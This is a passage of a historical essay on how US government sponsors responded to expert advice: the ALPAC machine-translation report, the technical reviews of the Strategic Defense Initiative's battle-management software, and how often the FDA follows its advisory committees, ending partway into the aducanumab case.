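Presidents kept the supersonic airliner going against their advisers' advice until Congress stopped it. The agencies that funded machine translation research, by contrast, asked outside experts about it and then largely stopped funding it. Machine translation means using a computer to turn text in one language into usable text in another without human help. In November 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that no computer could yet do this with general scientific writing, and that the government had no pressing need for one that could. Decades later, research on machine translation produced some of the central techniques of modern AI, so the advisers may have helped to stop something worthwhile.

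### The sponsors and their committee

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 items. Government funding followed. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reports that the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over roughly a decade, nearly half of it through the Air Force. The agencies mainly wanted to read Soviet science and technology. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) puts American spending on machine translation itself nearer $12–13 million, because the $20 million included computer equipment and linguistic research with other aims.

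In October 1963 the foundation's director, Leland Haworth, acting for all three sponsors, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. Frederick Seitz, the academy's president, formed it in April 1964. The sponsors paid its $59,000 cost and were the intended readers of its advice, but the academy, which was outside the government, convened the advisers and published their report.

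John Pierce, a communications engineer at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee. The other members were John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist; Eric Hamp, a linguist at Chicago, who replaced Charles Hockett of Cornell; David Hays of the RAND Corporation; and the computer scientists Anthony Oettinger of Harvard and Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, so they knew its problems first-hand but had probably made up their minds before the committee met. Hays also had a potential conflict of interest, because the committee wanted the government to support his own field, computational linguistics (the study of language with computers), instead of machine translation.

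The sponsors wanted advice on research and development in mechanical translation. The committee decided that an agency could justify such research either as good science broadly relevant to its mission or as a practical project that clearly promised to save money soon, improve performance or meet an operational need. It concluded that the sponsors had funded most of the work for practical reasons, so it first asked how much translation the government needed.

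### The supply of human translators

The committee found no shortage of translators. About three-quarters of the papers listed in a leading index of physics research were in English, and a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation. Its Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. The service charged $16 per thousand English words and guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. In Washington, 523 people had registered as translators with the government's employment office.

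Some agencies may have been translating too much. In a 1962 study, referees for American journals judged only 31 per cent of the papers from one translated Soviet physiology journal good enough to publish. The figure was 23 per cent for a biophysics journal and 76 per cent for a cancer journal. The committee said it was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers.

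### The quality and cost of machine output

To measure quality, Carroll took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book and had 36 people, half of whom knew Russian, rate 144 sentences. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, the readers without Russian gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study. Errors in the samples the committee printed help explain the low machine scores. One program gave "onion/bow" for a Russian word that has both meanings, and another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

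Human editors could correct such errors, but correction removed most of the savings. In a test of 23 translators, they averaged 8.7 words a minute both when translating from scratch and when correcting machine output. The four fastest translators produced 34 per cent less when correcting, while the four slowest produced 37 per cent more. In a separate test, people reading physics papers understood 13 per cent less of the corrected machine versions than of human translations, and 29 per cent less of the uncorrected ones.

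The Air Force had run a full-scale machine translation service in Ohio since February 1964. It employed 43 people, including editors, and took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, partly because documents waited at each stage. The committee estimated what an agency would pay under each available method to translate 11 million Russian words a year, enough for 50 analysts.

| Method | Estimated annual cost | Committee's rating |
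|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Machine output, uncorrected | Over $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |
| Machine output, corrected by editors | $400,000 | Fair |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |

Uncorrected machine output was by far the cheapest to produce, but it took about twice as long to read. The committee estimated that it saved $13.97 per thousand Russian words compared with the Joint Publications Research Service, but took each reader an extra 0.08 hours, worth 80 cents at $10 an hour. The net saving for *N* readers was therefore 13.97 − 0.80*N* dollars, which becomes a loss at 18 readers. One agency made 175 copies of most translations, so the committee calculated that it would lose a great deal of money by using machine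 output. The calculation assumed that somebody read every copy, although the committee itself worried about translations that nobody read.

The committee admitted that these estimates were rough. Its figure for computer-made glossaries relied on reports of time saved at two European agencies, and it did not know what the agencies' systems cost. In another test, seven editors ranked ten translations and generally preferred the Joint Publications Research Service's work to the Air Force's, but the difference was small enough to have arisen by chance. The evidence that machine output was worse than good human translation was much stronger than the evidence on cost.

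### What the committee recommended

ALPAC found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended that the government fund two areas. One was computational linguistics, which sponsors should judge as science and not by its use to translators. The other was practical improvement of translation, including better ways to measure quality, faster production and computer aids for human translators. The West German armed forces were testing one such aid, a computer-made list of the technical terms in each document. Translators without the list took 66 per cent longer on average.

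The committee wanted some research on machine translation to continue, though not for any foreseeable practical benefit. Its recommendations for linguistics included experiments in translation. Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had told Pierce that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that nobody knew how soon.

Before publication, the academy worried that officials would read the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics as well, so Pierce wrote a statement proposing $2.5–3 million a year for the field at four or five centres. Harvey Brooks, who had served on the reactor safety committee in 1956 and now chaired the academy's science policy committee, sent the statement to Seitz in July 1966. The academy printed it at the front of the report.

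### The cuts

The National Science Foundation acted first. *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation* (Titus, 1967) reports that by March 1967 the foundation's information office had dropped all direct support for machine translation. The foundation had also moved computational linguistics to its social science division, which renewed some projects. People in Washington believed that the CIA agreed with the committee, but nobody outside the agency knew. The Air Force had hardly changed its programme, though its officials found it harder to defend to their superiors.

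The longer-term effect was much larger. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. A project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Several projects had ended before the report appeared, and Georgetown's had received no funding after 1963, so the report did not cause every closure.

The sponsors were much slower to accept the committee's advice on what to support. Kay (1973) wrote that none of the positive recommendations had been acted on, and that for almost ten years anyone asking for money for work on language and computers could expect a swift refusal. The foundation's early renewals suggest that this is too sweeping, but Slocum, in *Later Years*, also remembers cuts across the whole field. Slocum took over the Texas project in 1979, after the university had revived it with money from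 the German company Siemens. By then other language researchers blamed machine translation for the loss of their own funding. When Slocum first presented a paper on the subject, in 1980, a married couple in the audience shouted throughout the question period.

Pierce's statement was meant to prevent this result, but it failed. The committee could publish balanced recommendations, but it could not make the sponsors adopt them together, and cutting a programme was easier than building another.

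### Too young to judge?

Critics of the report thought twelve years was too short a trial. Winfred Lehmann, who led the Texas project and had given evidence to the committee, compared machine translation to a new heart pump. He told Titus that if the pump did not work at once, doctors would keep experimenting rather than shelve it and go back to theory.

In the committee's defence, it used the sponsors' own test. They had paid for a practical tool, and the field's promoters had encouraged them to expect one soon. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people. The committee also explicitly supported further research as science. But dividing research into pure science and projects with early practical results left little room for the long-term work on a useful machine that Lehmann and Yngve wanted to do.

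Other critics said the committee had answered its own question badly. Government research managers complained to Titus that the data on the Air Force's system dated from 1964 and that the committee had ignored later improvements. They also denied there was a surplus of translators. Some of the 523 in Washington were immigrants on visitors' visas or people nobody had tested on technical documents, and the Air Force had advertised two translating jobs nationwide without filling them.

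The report's most serious omission was the experience of satisfied users. An official told Nelson (1967) that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory regularly read uncorrected machine translations. These translations cost no less than human ones but arrived much sooner. *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) adds that scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, chose machine translation when offered either kind. Macdonald complained that the committee had not talked to the Georgetown team, whose system both places used. The committee had argued that quality should suit the reader's needs, so it should have asked these readers. Still, a few dozen satisfied scientists would not have justified a national programme costing millions.

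### Why the sponsors listened

Nelson reports that the sponsors had grown more pessimistic and reduced funding over the four or five years before they asked for advice. The spending figures in ALPAC only partly support this. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $560,000 in 1962, though it jumped again in 1964, and the CIA's listed payments ended in 1963. But the National Science Foundation's grants rose from just under $1 million in 1962 to nearly $1.5 million in 1964. The foundation made the clearest cut after the report, so the committee probably changed the foundation's policy rather than merely confirming a decline.

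The programme was also small and had few defenders. It had cost about $20 million, compared with nearly $1 billion for the airliner, and no large industry depended on it. Itek had opened a translation centre in New York but closed it within months, and IBM had moved towards more basic research. Two industry researchers told the committee that they would not advise their companies to offer a translation service. The Air Force, which had a working system and staff to run it, changed least.

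Fear of a rival had also weakened. Americans had taken considerable interest in Soviet machine translation in the 1950s, but the critics whom Nelson and Titus quoted in 1967 did not argue that the Soviet Union would get ahead. Even if it had, the United States could still have used human translators to read Soviet research, so the committee could offer the sponsors another way to get what they wanted. The committee also told them that their goal was out of reach for now, whereas the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had asked the government to give up a weapon they thought it could probably build. A programme that seems unlikely to work is much easier to give up, especially when the agencies funding it can act on the advice without asking Congress or the president.

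### The judgement after later advances

The committee was right about the near future. Macdonald predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years if a project like Georgetown's received $150,000 a year. That forecast never had a fair test. But Troike, who wanted a new research effort, thought existing programs had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the time allowed. Troike called the committee's conclusion "not strictly justified" but the funding cut "timely".

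Yngve was right about the longer term. In the 1990s researchers turned to statistical methods that learned from large collections of texts and their human translations. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts how later work on machine translation led to attention, a technique that lets a model weigh which parts of a text matter most for the word it is producing, and in 2017 to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. These advances owe little to the hand-written grammars and dictionaries of the 1960s. The committee did not foresee this route either. It expected progress to come from better linguistic theory, though it did warn that small experiments were deceptive and that the real problems appeared only at a large scale.

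The later success of machine translation therefore does not show that steady funding after 1966 would have brought it sooner. Researchers in Europe and Japan kept making progress, but they did not produce high-quality automatic translation of general text in the 1970s either. The loss to the United States is clearer. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian and overlooking the needs of international business. He thinks this damaged American work on other languages for two decades. Slocum's team completed a working translation system in 1984 and delivered it to the German company Siemens.

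## Advice on the software for missile defence, 1983–1995

The agencies funding machine translation largely stopped after their advisers said a useful system was out of reach for now. In 1985 a computer scientist gave the Pentagon a similar warning about the software for a national missile defence, but the programme continued. Over the next three years, a panel hired by the programme, a professional society of physicists and an office working for Congress all examined whether such a defence could work.

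### A goal announced before the review

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His science adviser, George Keyworth, had learned of the plan only days earlier, and the White House's outside science advisers had not reviewed it. The main technical study came after the speech, from a team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA. The team analysed whether an effective defence was feasible and proposed a research programme, according to the Reagan Library's *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study* (2025). In October 1983 the team warned in its volume on computing that the software would be far more complex and difficult than any yet produced.

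The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, known as Star Wars. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, an office under the defense secretary, ran it. Its planners wanted several layers of defence. Weapons in orbit would attack Soviet missiles during the few minutes when their engines were burning. Each surviving missile could release about ten warheads, along with decoys, and these would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Rockets launched from the ground would make a final attempt to destroy the warheads as they re-entered the atmosphere, a phase that might last only 40 seconds. The "battle management" software would have to detect the launches, track every object, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether they had hit.

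### Parnas's resignation

In 1985 the organisation appointed a panel on computing for battle management and paid its members $1,000 a day. One member was David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada who had helped to develop software for Navy aircraft. He recalled in *SDI* (Parnas, 1988) that he was invited in May. He resigned on 28 June, after attending the panel's first meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* described him as the first scientist hired by the programme who was known to have quit.

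Parnas was hard to dismiss as a political opponent because he had spent years as a military consultant and had no general objection to weapons work. With his resignation, he sent the organisation eight short essays, which he then published in full in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

The essays began with the difference between software and most other engineering. A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in how far it bends, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. Software has no such continuity. It can be in an enormous number of different states, and a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different result. Testing every state is impossible, so programmers make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. Parnas argued that missile defence ruled out this process at every step:

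1. **Unknown targets.** Software that aims weapons must rely on assumptions about what the targets look like and how they move. The Soviet Union could change its warheads and decoys, even on the day of the attack.
2. **Unknown conditions.** An attack would destroy some of the satellites and communication links, and nobody could predict which. Engineers had built systems that survived the loss of parts, but only where failures were predictable, rare and independent of one another, and where there was spare capacity and no rigid deadline.
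3. **No realistic test.** Even a minor change to the software in a military aircraft required ground tests and then flights in near-battle conditions, and errors still appeared in combat. Nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test the whole defence.
4. **No repairs in use.** Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to correct software, and had left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear attack would be over before anyone could find an error.

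He concluded that the country could never believe "with any confidence" that it had succeeded. The argument shows that nobody would have good grounds for relying on the software, even if it happened to work. Anyone who has to write a safety case for an AI system that cannot be fully tested faces the same difficulty.

Parnas also considered several possible solutions. Better programming methods reduced errors but worked best for people who had built a similar system before, and nobody had. Mathematical proofs of correctness had covered only programs under 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew enough to write a trustworthy specification. The artificial intelligence of the time often copied the rules that human experts used, but no expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

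### Pay and interests

In his last essay, Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood "to profit from continuation of the program" and that none had built battle-management software. In his resignation letter, quoted in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), he said many people saw the programme as a "pot of gold" for research. Some had told him privately that the software could not be built but that the project should continue because it might pay for good work. He asked whether that was honest towards the public, which was paying in the hope of a defence.

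The daily fee was probably a smaller conflict of interest than the prospect of research money, and it had not stopped Parnas from resigning. The rest of the panel came from four universities, the Office of Naval Research and two companies. The panel's eventual report recommended research on software, several competing simulators with academic involvement, and a computer network linking contractors. The proposals were reasonable, but they would also have sent money to people much like the panel's members. This does not make the panel's technical argument wrong, and Parnas offered no evidence that any member had changed an opinion for money.

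In the programme's first response, James Offutt, a Navy officer and deputy director for battle management, conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that existing methods would not produce reliable software. He said the programme existed to find better methods, and that computer simulations could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way.

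### The Eastport reply

The remaining members, who became known as the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days over the summer. Their report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded that the software could be built with technology "that could be developed within the next several years", provided that the programme chose a design that kept the software simple. None of the contractors' designs that the panel saw did so. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition costing less than 5 per cent of the total.

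The panel agreed with Parnas on more than its conclusion suggests. It expected the software to contain errors, considered a full-scale test impossible short of war, and did not think that artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical proof would solve the problem. It disagreed with him about whether arranging the system differently could make up for these limits.

The Fletcher study had used an idealised model in which every weapon and sensor shared information about every object. The Eastport group preferred a loose hierarchy. Satellites would form local battle groups that acted largely on their own and changed as the satellites moved along their orbits. Only central command and the combining of readings from nearby sensors would need close coordination. Some battle groups might fire at the same target, but the panel estimated that enough coordination to prevent this and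 leave no gaps in coverage would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

The main benefit would be in testing. The panel compared its design with the American missile force, which nobody had tested as a whole either. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many missiles would hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. If battle groups were nearly independent, tests of one group would also show how the whole defence would perform.

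This was the best answer to Parnas, but it depended on the groups failing independently. If they all ran the same software, a decoy that fooled one might fool all of them. The panel knew of this problem, since it wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers tended to make the same mistakes. Testing one group also would not reveal how it would behave against Soviet decoys that nobody had seen. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* later argued more simply that the rest of a decentralised system would survive if one small part failed, which is true if a computer breaks but not if every part has the same error.

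In February 1986 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization said the report matched its view that battle management could be the hardest part of the programme. The panel had been frank about the contractors' work, but its instructions were to devise a computing response and recommend research, so it had not been asked whether the goal made sense.

### The physicists' study of beam weapons

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, authorised a study in November 1983 of directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. The society sought money from two private foundations and chose the study's members itself, from universities, industry, weapons laboratories and the military. The government gave the members access to classified information.

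*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis) reports the study's findings on the gap between existing devices and a useful weapon. The study did not cover software. Chemical lasers had reached about 200 kilowatts and needed at least a hundred times more power. Excimer lasers, which use short-lived molecules to produce ultraviolet light, had delivered pulses of about 10 kilojoules and needed at least 100 megajoules, ten thousand times as much. Even in the best circumstances, the group expected a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective.

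Because the group had access to secrets, the government controlled publication of its report. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, in September 1986 the group submitted a report it considered unclassified. In December the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization told the group that roughly half of the report was classified. The members rewrote the disputed passages, and several departments then reviewed the text. In March 1987 the members received a version with so many deletions that they refused it. After more negotiation, the society released the report on 23 April, about seven months after it was first submitted.

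Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, published a 70-page challenge to the study within weeks. *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) records his argument with the study's chairmen over whether its timetable was too pessimistic. The estimate of a decade was a judgement about future progress and could fairly be disputed, but the power gaps came from a comparison with existing devices. The report did less damage to the programme's immediate plans than to Reagan's goal, because by then officials wanted to begin with small rockets that destroyed missiles by colliding with them.

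### Congress asks its own experts

Congress had meanwhile asked the Office of Technology Assessment, its own expert office, whether the defence was feasible and could survive an attack, and the request specifically included the software. The Office's staff wrote the report with help from an outside advisory panel under Guyford Stever, who had taken over some of the presidential science adviser's duties in 1973. Parnas and Seitz were both on the panel, along with executives from defence companies and Richard Garwin, the critic of the supersonic airliner. A scientist from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization attended as an observer. The panel's members did not have to endorse the report, whose conclusions were the Office's own.

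The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability" that the software would fail catastrophically the first time the system was used in a war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the expected performance, so a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer. The Office used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously and did not give a number. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* went further and said that a catastrophic failure was likely.

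Supporters of the programme often pointed to the American telephone network as a large and reliable software system. The Office compared the two, and added Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence:

| What makes software dependable | Telephone network | Safeguard | Strategic defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long use in real conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Operating conditions known in advance | Yes | No | No |
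| Failures that do little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar earlier systems to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |

Engineers who maintained the telephone network had told Congress that the network's new software still contained about one error per thousand lines after rigorous testing. They could correct those errors while other switching centres carried the calls.

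The Office also examined the Eastport proposal and argued that if battle groups shared less information, each would need more complex software, because it would have to track more objects itself and perhaps identify decoys alone. Sharing a little information would be almost as hard to program as sharing a lot. The Eastport group had not released the analysis behind its 20 per cent estimate.

Programme officials replied that they could manage the software problems and test the system adequately. They noted that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without complete tests. The Office partly accepted the comparison, since both superpowers already relied on nuclear forces that nobody had tested in war. It added that the Soviet Union could not be sure the defence would fail, so even doubtful software might discourage an attack. The United States would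 still be unwise to make a major change in its nuclear strategy because of a defence it did not trust.

Because the Office was outside the programme, it could report on work that officials had not done. It found no serious study of what would happen if both countries put similar defences in space, where each might gain by attacking the other's defences first. It also looked repeatedly for an adequate analysis of space mines, which are satellites that could follow an American satellite and explode beside it, but found none.

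But the Office needed the Pentagon to clear its work. It gave Congress a classified report in August 1987, but negotiations delayed the public version until May 1988. The Pentagon withheld the last three chapters, on Soviet countermeasures and the defence's ability to survive an attack. The Office protested that this "stifles rational public debate" without keeping anything new from an enemy. It printed the chapters' main conclusions and tables of contents.

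### Smaller goals and a smaller budget

By 1987 the programme proposed a defence in three phases. The first, with rockets in orbit and on the ground, would make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. Only the third was meant to eliminate the threat from ballistic missiles. The Office thought the first phase might be technically possible between 1995 and 2000, on optimistic assumptions, and might destroy anywhere from a few attacking warheads to a modest fraction of them.

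The smaller goal weakened Parnas's objection more than the Eastport design had. A country needs great confidence in the software to give up its nuclear weapons in favour of a defence, but much less if it keeps them and only wants to complicate an enemy's plans.

The advisers do not deserve the credit for this change. A White House pamphlet already described the programme's purpose as strengthening deterrence in January 1985, five months before Parnas resigned. Officials began to study the first phase in the autumn of 1986, before either the physicists or the Office had reported. Technical doubts may have encouraged officials to aim lower, but these doubts were common both inside and outside the programme.

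The evidence on funding is similar. In 1985 officials hoped to spend $33 billion over six years. Mohr reported that Congress had cut $400 million from the previous year's request and would probably cut at least $700 million from the next. The cuts had therefore begun before any of this advice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*, the country was spending about $4 billion a year on missile-defence research by 1988. The expert reports gave sceptics in Congress better arguments for restraint, but nothing shows how many votes they changed.

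The United States never deployed the first phase. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards defence against limited missile strikes, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles. The end of the Cold War explains these later changes much better than the software reports do.

Parnas was not punished as Oppenheimer had been. Congress's experts sought his advice, and in 1987 an association of computing professionals gave him an award for social responsibility, according to his CV.

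### The Office of Technology Assessment and its closure

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get technical advice from outside the executive branch. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the Office and appointed its director, who had no vote on the board. A separate advisory council brought in outsiders, including the former astronaut Sally Ride. Permanent staff wrote the reports and consulted a new panel of experts and interested parties for each major study. The Office normally published its work and set out options for Congress instead of recommending one. The options in its missile-defence report ranged from accepting the three-phase plan to returning to a smaller research effort.

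This arrangement gave neither party sole control and protected the Office from the agencies it studied, but not from Congress itself. Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own budget. In 1995 they ended the Office's funding, about $22 million a year. Critics said its reports arrived too late for legislators to use and duplicated work by other bodies. Some conservatives also considered the Office biased, partly because of its scepticism about missile defence.

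The complaint about speed was partly justified. Congress ordered the missile-defence study in its budget for the 1986 fiscal year and did not receive even the classified version until August 1987. But the Pentagon caused much of the delay after that, and a quicker study would have had less time to test officials' claims. This report gives less support to the charge of bias, because it included the programme's replies and acknowledged its technical achievements.

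Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the Office by funding it. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million for this, but the final budget left the money out. Members of both parties introduced a bill that year to revive and modernise the Office, but it also failed, and no attempt since has succeeded. The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of the work. It set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, but that team has no bipartisan board of legislators to choose its studies.

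## How often American health agencies follow their expert committees

The disputes over missile defence and other programmes are single cases, so they do not show how often decision-makers follow advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has asked outside experts to vote in public on hundreds of them, enough to estimate a rate. Researchers who compared the votes with the agency's decisions found that they agreed in about four cases out of five, or slightly more. It is much less certain how much of that agreement the committees caused. Since 2025, officials have consulted the drug committees less and replaced every member of a vaccine committee.

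### How an FDA committee works

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to the Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The agency appoints the members, generally for terms of several years, and can add temporary members who know a particular disease. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues found in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (2024) that temporary members made up about half of the voters at 88 meetings. The agency can therefore change much of a committee's voting membership for each meeting.

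FDA staff decide whether to consult a committee, and they write the questions it will answer. Before the meeting, the agency and the company publish briefing papers on the evidence. At the meeting, each presents its case, members of the public can speak, and committee members vote on the record and explain their votes.

Members must disclose their finances and may not take part in a meeting that could affect their financial interests, but the agency can grant waivers. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* described the two tests that officials applied in 2006: whether the interest was too small to affect the member's integrity, and whether the agency's need for the member outweighed the conflict.

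Cautious advisers to the FDA have an advantage that the opponents of the hydrogen bomb lacked. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a doubtful committee only has to persuade the agency to wait.

### The measured rates

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings on drugs and medical devices at which committees voted between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. The table uses the breakdown in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019). For safety actions, such as a new warning or a withdrawal from sale, "more lenient" means the FDA did not act within a year.

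| Type of decision | Meetings | Agency stricter | Agency more lenient | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 271 | 48 | 8 | 21% |
| New use of an approved product | 78 | 13 | 1 | 18% |
| Safety action | 27 | 1 | 12 | 48% |

The last row suggests that agencies follow advice less often when it involves interfering with a product already on the market. But 27 meetings is a small sample, and a later study found much closer agreement between agency and committee on safety.

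*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with a later decision, 262 (88 per cent) matched it. On safety, 23 of 26 votes matched. These results may differ from Zhang and colleagues' partly because Daval and colleagues did not stop counting decisions after a year.

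Time also explains an apparent contradiction about which side is more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers, while Daval and colleagues found that it more often approved drugs its advisers had opposed. The second study's figures for new drugs show how both can be true:

| Outcome for new drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
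| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |

The later column leaves out eight votes that a second committee meeting superseded. After one year, the agency had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved 8 that they opposed. By late 2022, those numbers were 5 and 20. Many of the drugs it first held back eventually reached the market, as did a third of the drugs its advisers opposed.

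A negative vote therefore tended to come before a long delay rather than a permanent refusal. Among drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so a late approval did not necessarily overrule the committee. But the agency seldom asked the advisers to review the new evidence, and it called a second vote on only eight drugs. Six of these had lost the first vote, and all eight won the second and were then approved.

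### Why agreement does not prove influence

The agency and its advisers would often agree even if the agency ignored their advice, because both favour most drugs. In the later column of Daval and colleagues' figures, committees supported 71 per cent of the drugs and the agency approved 78 per cent. Two unrelated sets of decisions with those proportions would match about 62 per cent of the time. The votes and decisions actually matched 88 per cent of the time, so they are clearly connected, but the connection has several possible causes.

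Daval and colleagues suggest three explanations for agreement between an agency and its advisers. The advisers may persuade the agency. They may reach the decision it would have made anyway, which is likely when both have read the same trial results and staff analysis. Or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency disagreed with its committee more often when the committee was divided. This could mean that a united committee is more persuasive, or that evidence strong enough to unite a committee also convinces the agency's staff.

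The agreement rate is also hard to interpret because agencies choose which cases to send to committees. An agency that consults experts only on close calls will disagree with them more often than one that also sends them easy cases. An agency can also avoid an unwelcome vote by not consulting the committee. Daval and colleagues cite the third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, which a committee declined to endorse for the general population and the FDA authorised a few months later without consulting the committee again. The agreement rate also doesn't reflect how often committees meet. It hardly changed while the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

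The wording of the question matters too. In 2019 the FDA asked its cancer drug committee whether to delay a decision on selinexor, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had reported. The committee voted 8–5 to wait, but the agency approved the drug before the results arrived. Members who voted to wait had not necessarily judged the drug a failure, but both studies had to record each meeting as a yes or a no. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that this method misses members' hesitation about their own votes.

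Neither study compared what agency staff intended before each meeting with what they did afterwards, so the 88 per cent is best read as an upper limit on how often advice changed a decision. The true share is probably far lower, since many votes must have confirmed what staff already thought.

### Members' financial ties

Drug committees also provide the best evidence on whether money affects expert advice, because members disclose many of their interests and then vote by name. Lurie and colleagues' *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), in the Journal of the American Medical Association, found a weak statistical link between some kinds of financial tie and members' votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any of the 76 votes on particular drugs. That calculation removes their votes but not the effect of anything they said to persuade other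 members, so Econlib, an economics website, went too far in arguing that the result undercut the study's own call for panels free of such ties.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed a much larger data set of almost 16,000 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about one and a half times the odds of voting in its favour. For those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were nearly five times as high. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

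One explanation is that a consultant with many clients does not depend on any of them. But a doctor may also choose to work for a company because its drug already looks promising, in which case the opinion came before the money. Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) adds to the doubt about whether money sways votes. It found a weak link between conflicts of interest and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did.

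These studies cover only people whom the agency allowed to vote after checking their interests, so they do not show what would happen without the checks. The evidence against some other participants is stronger. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of research up to November 2024, found that members of the public with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at some meetings more than half of these representatives were active in groups partly funded by drug companies.

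### Aducanumab

The best-known recent case of rejected advice concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen. It is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large, identical trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. In more complete data, patients on a high dose declined somewhat more slowly in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit.

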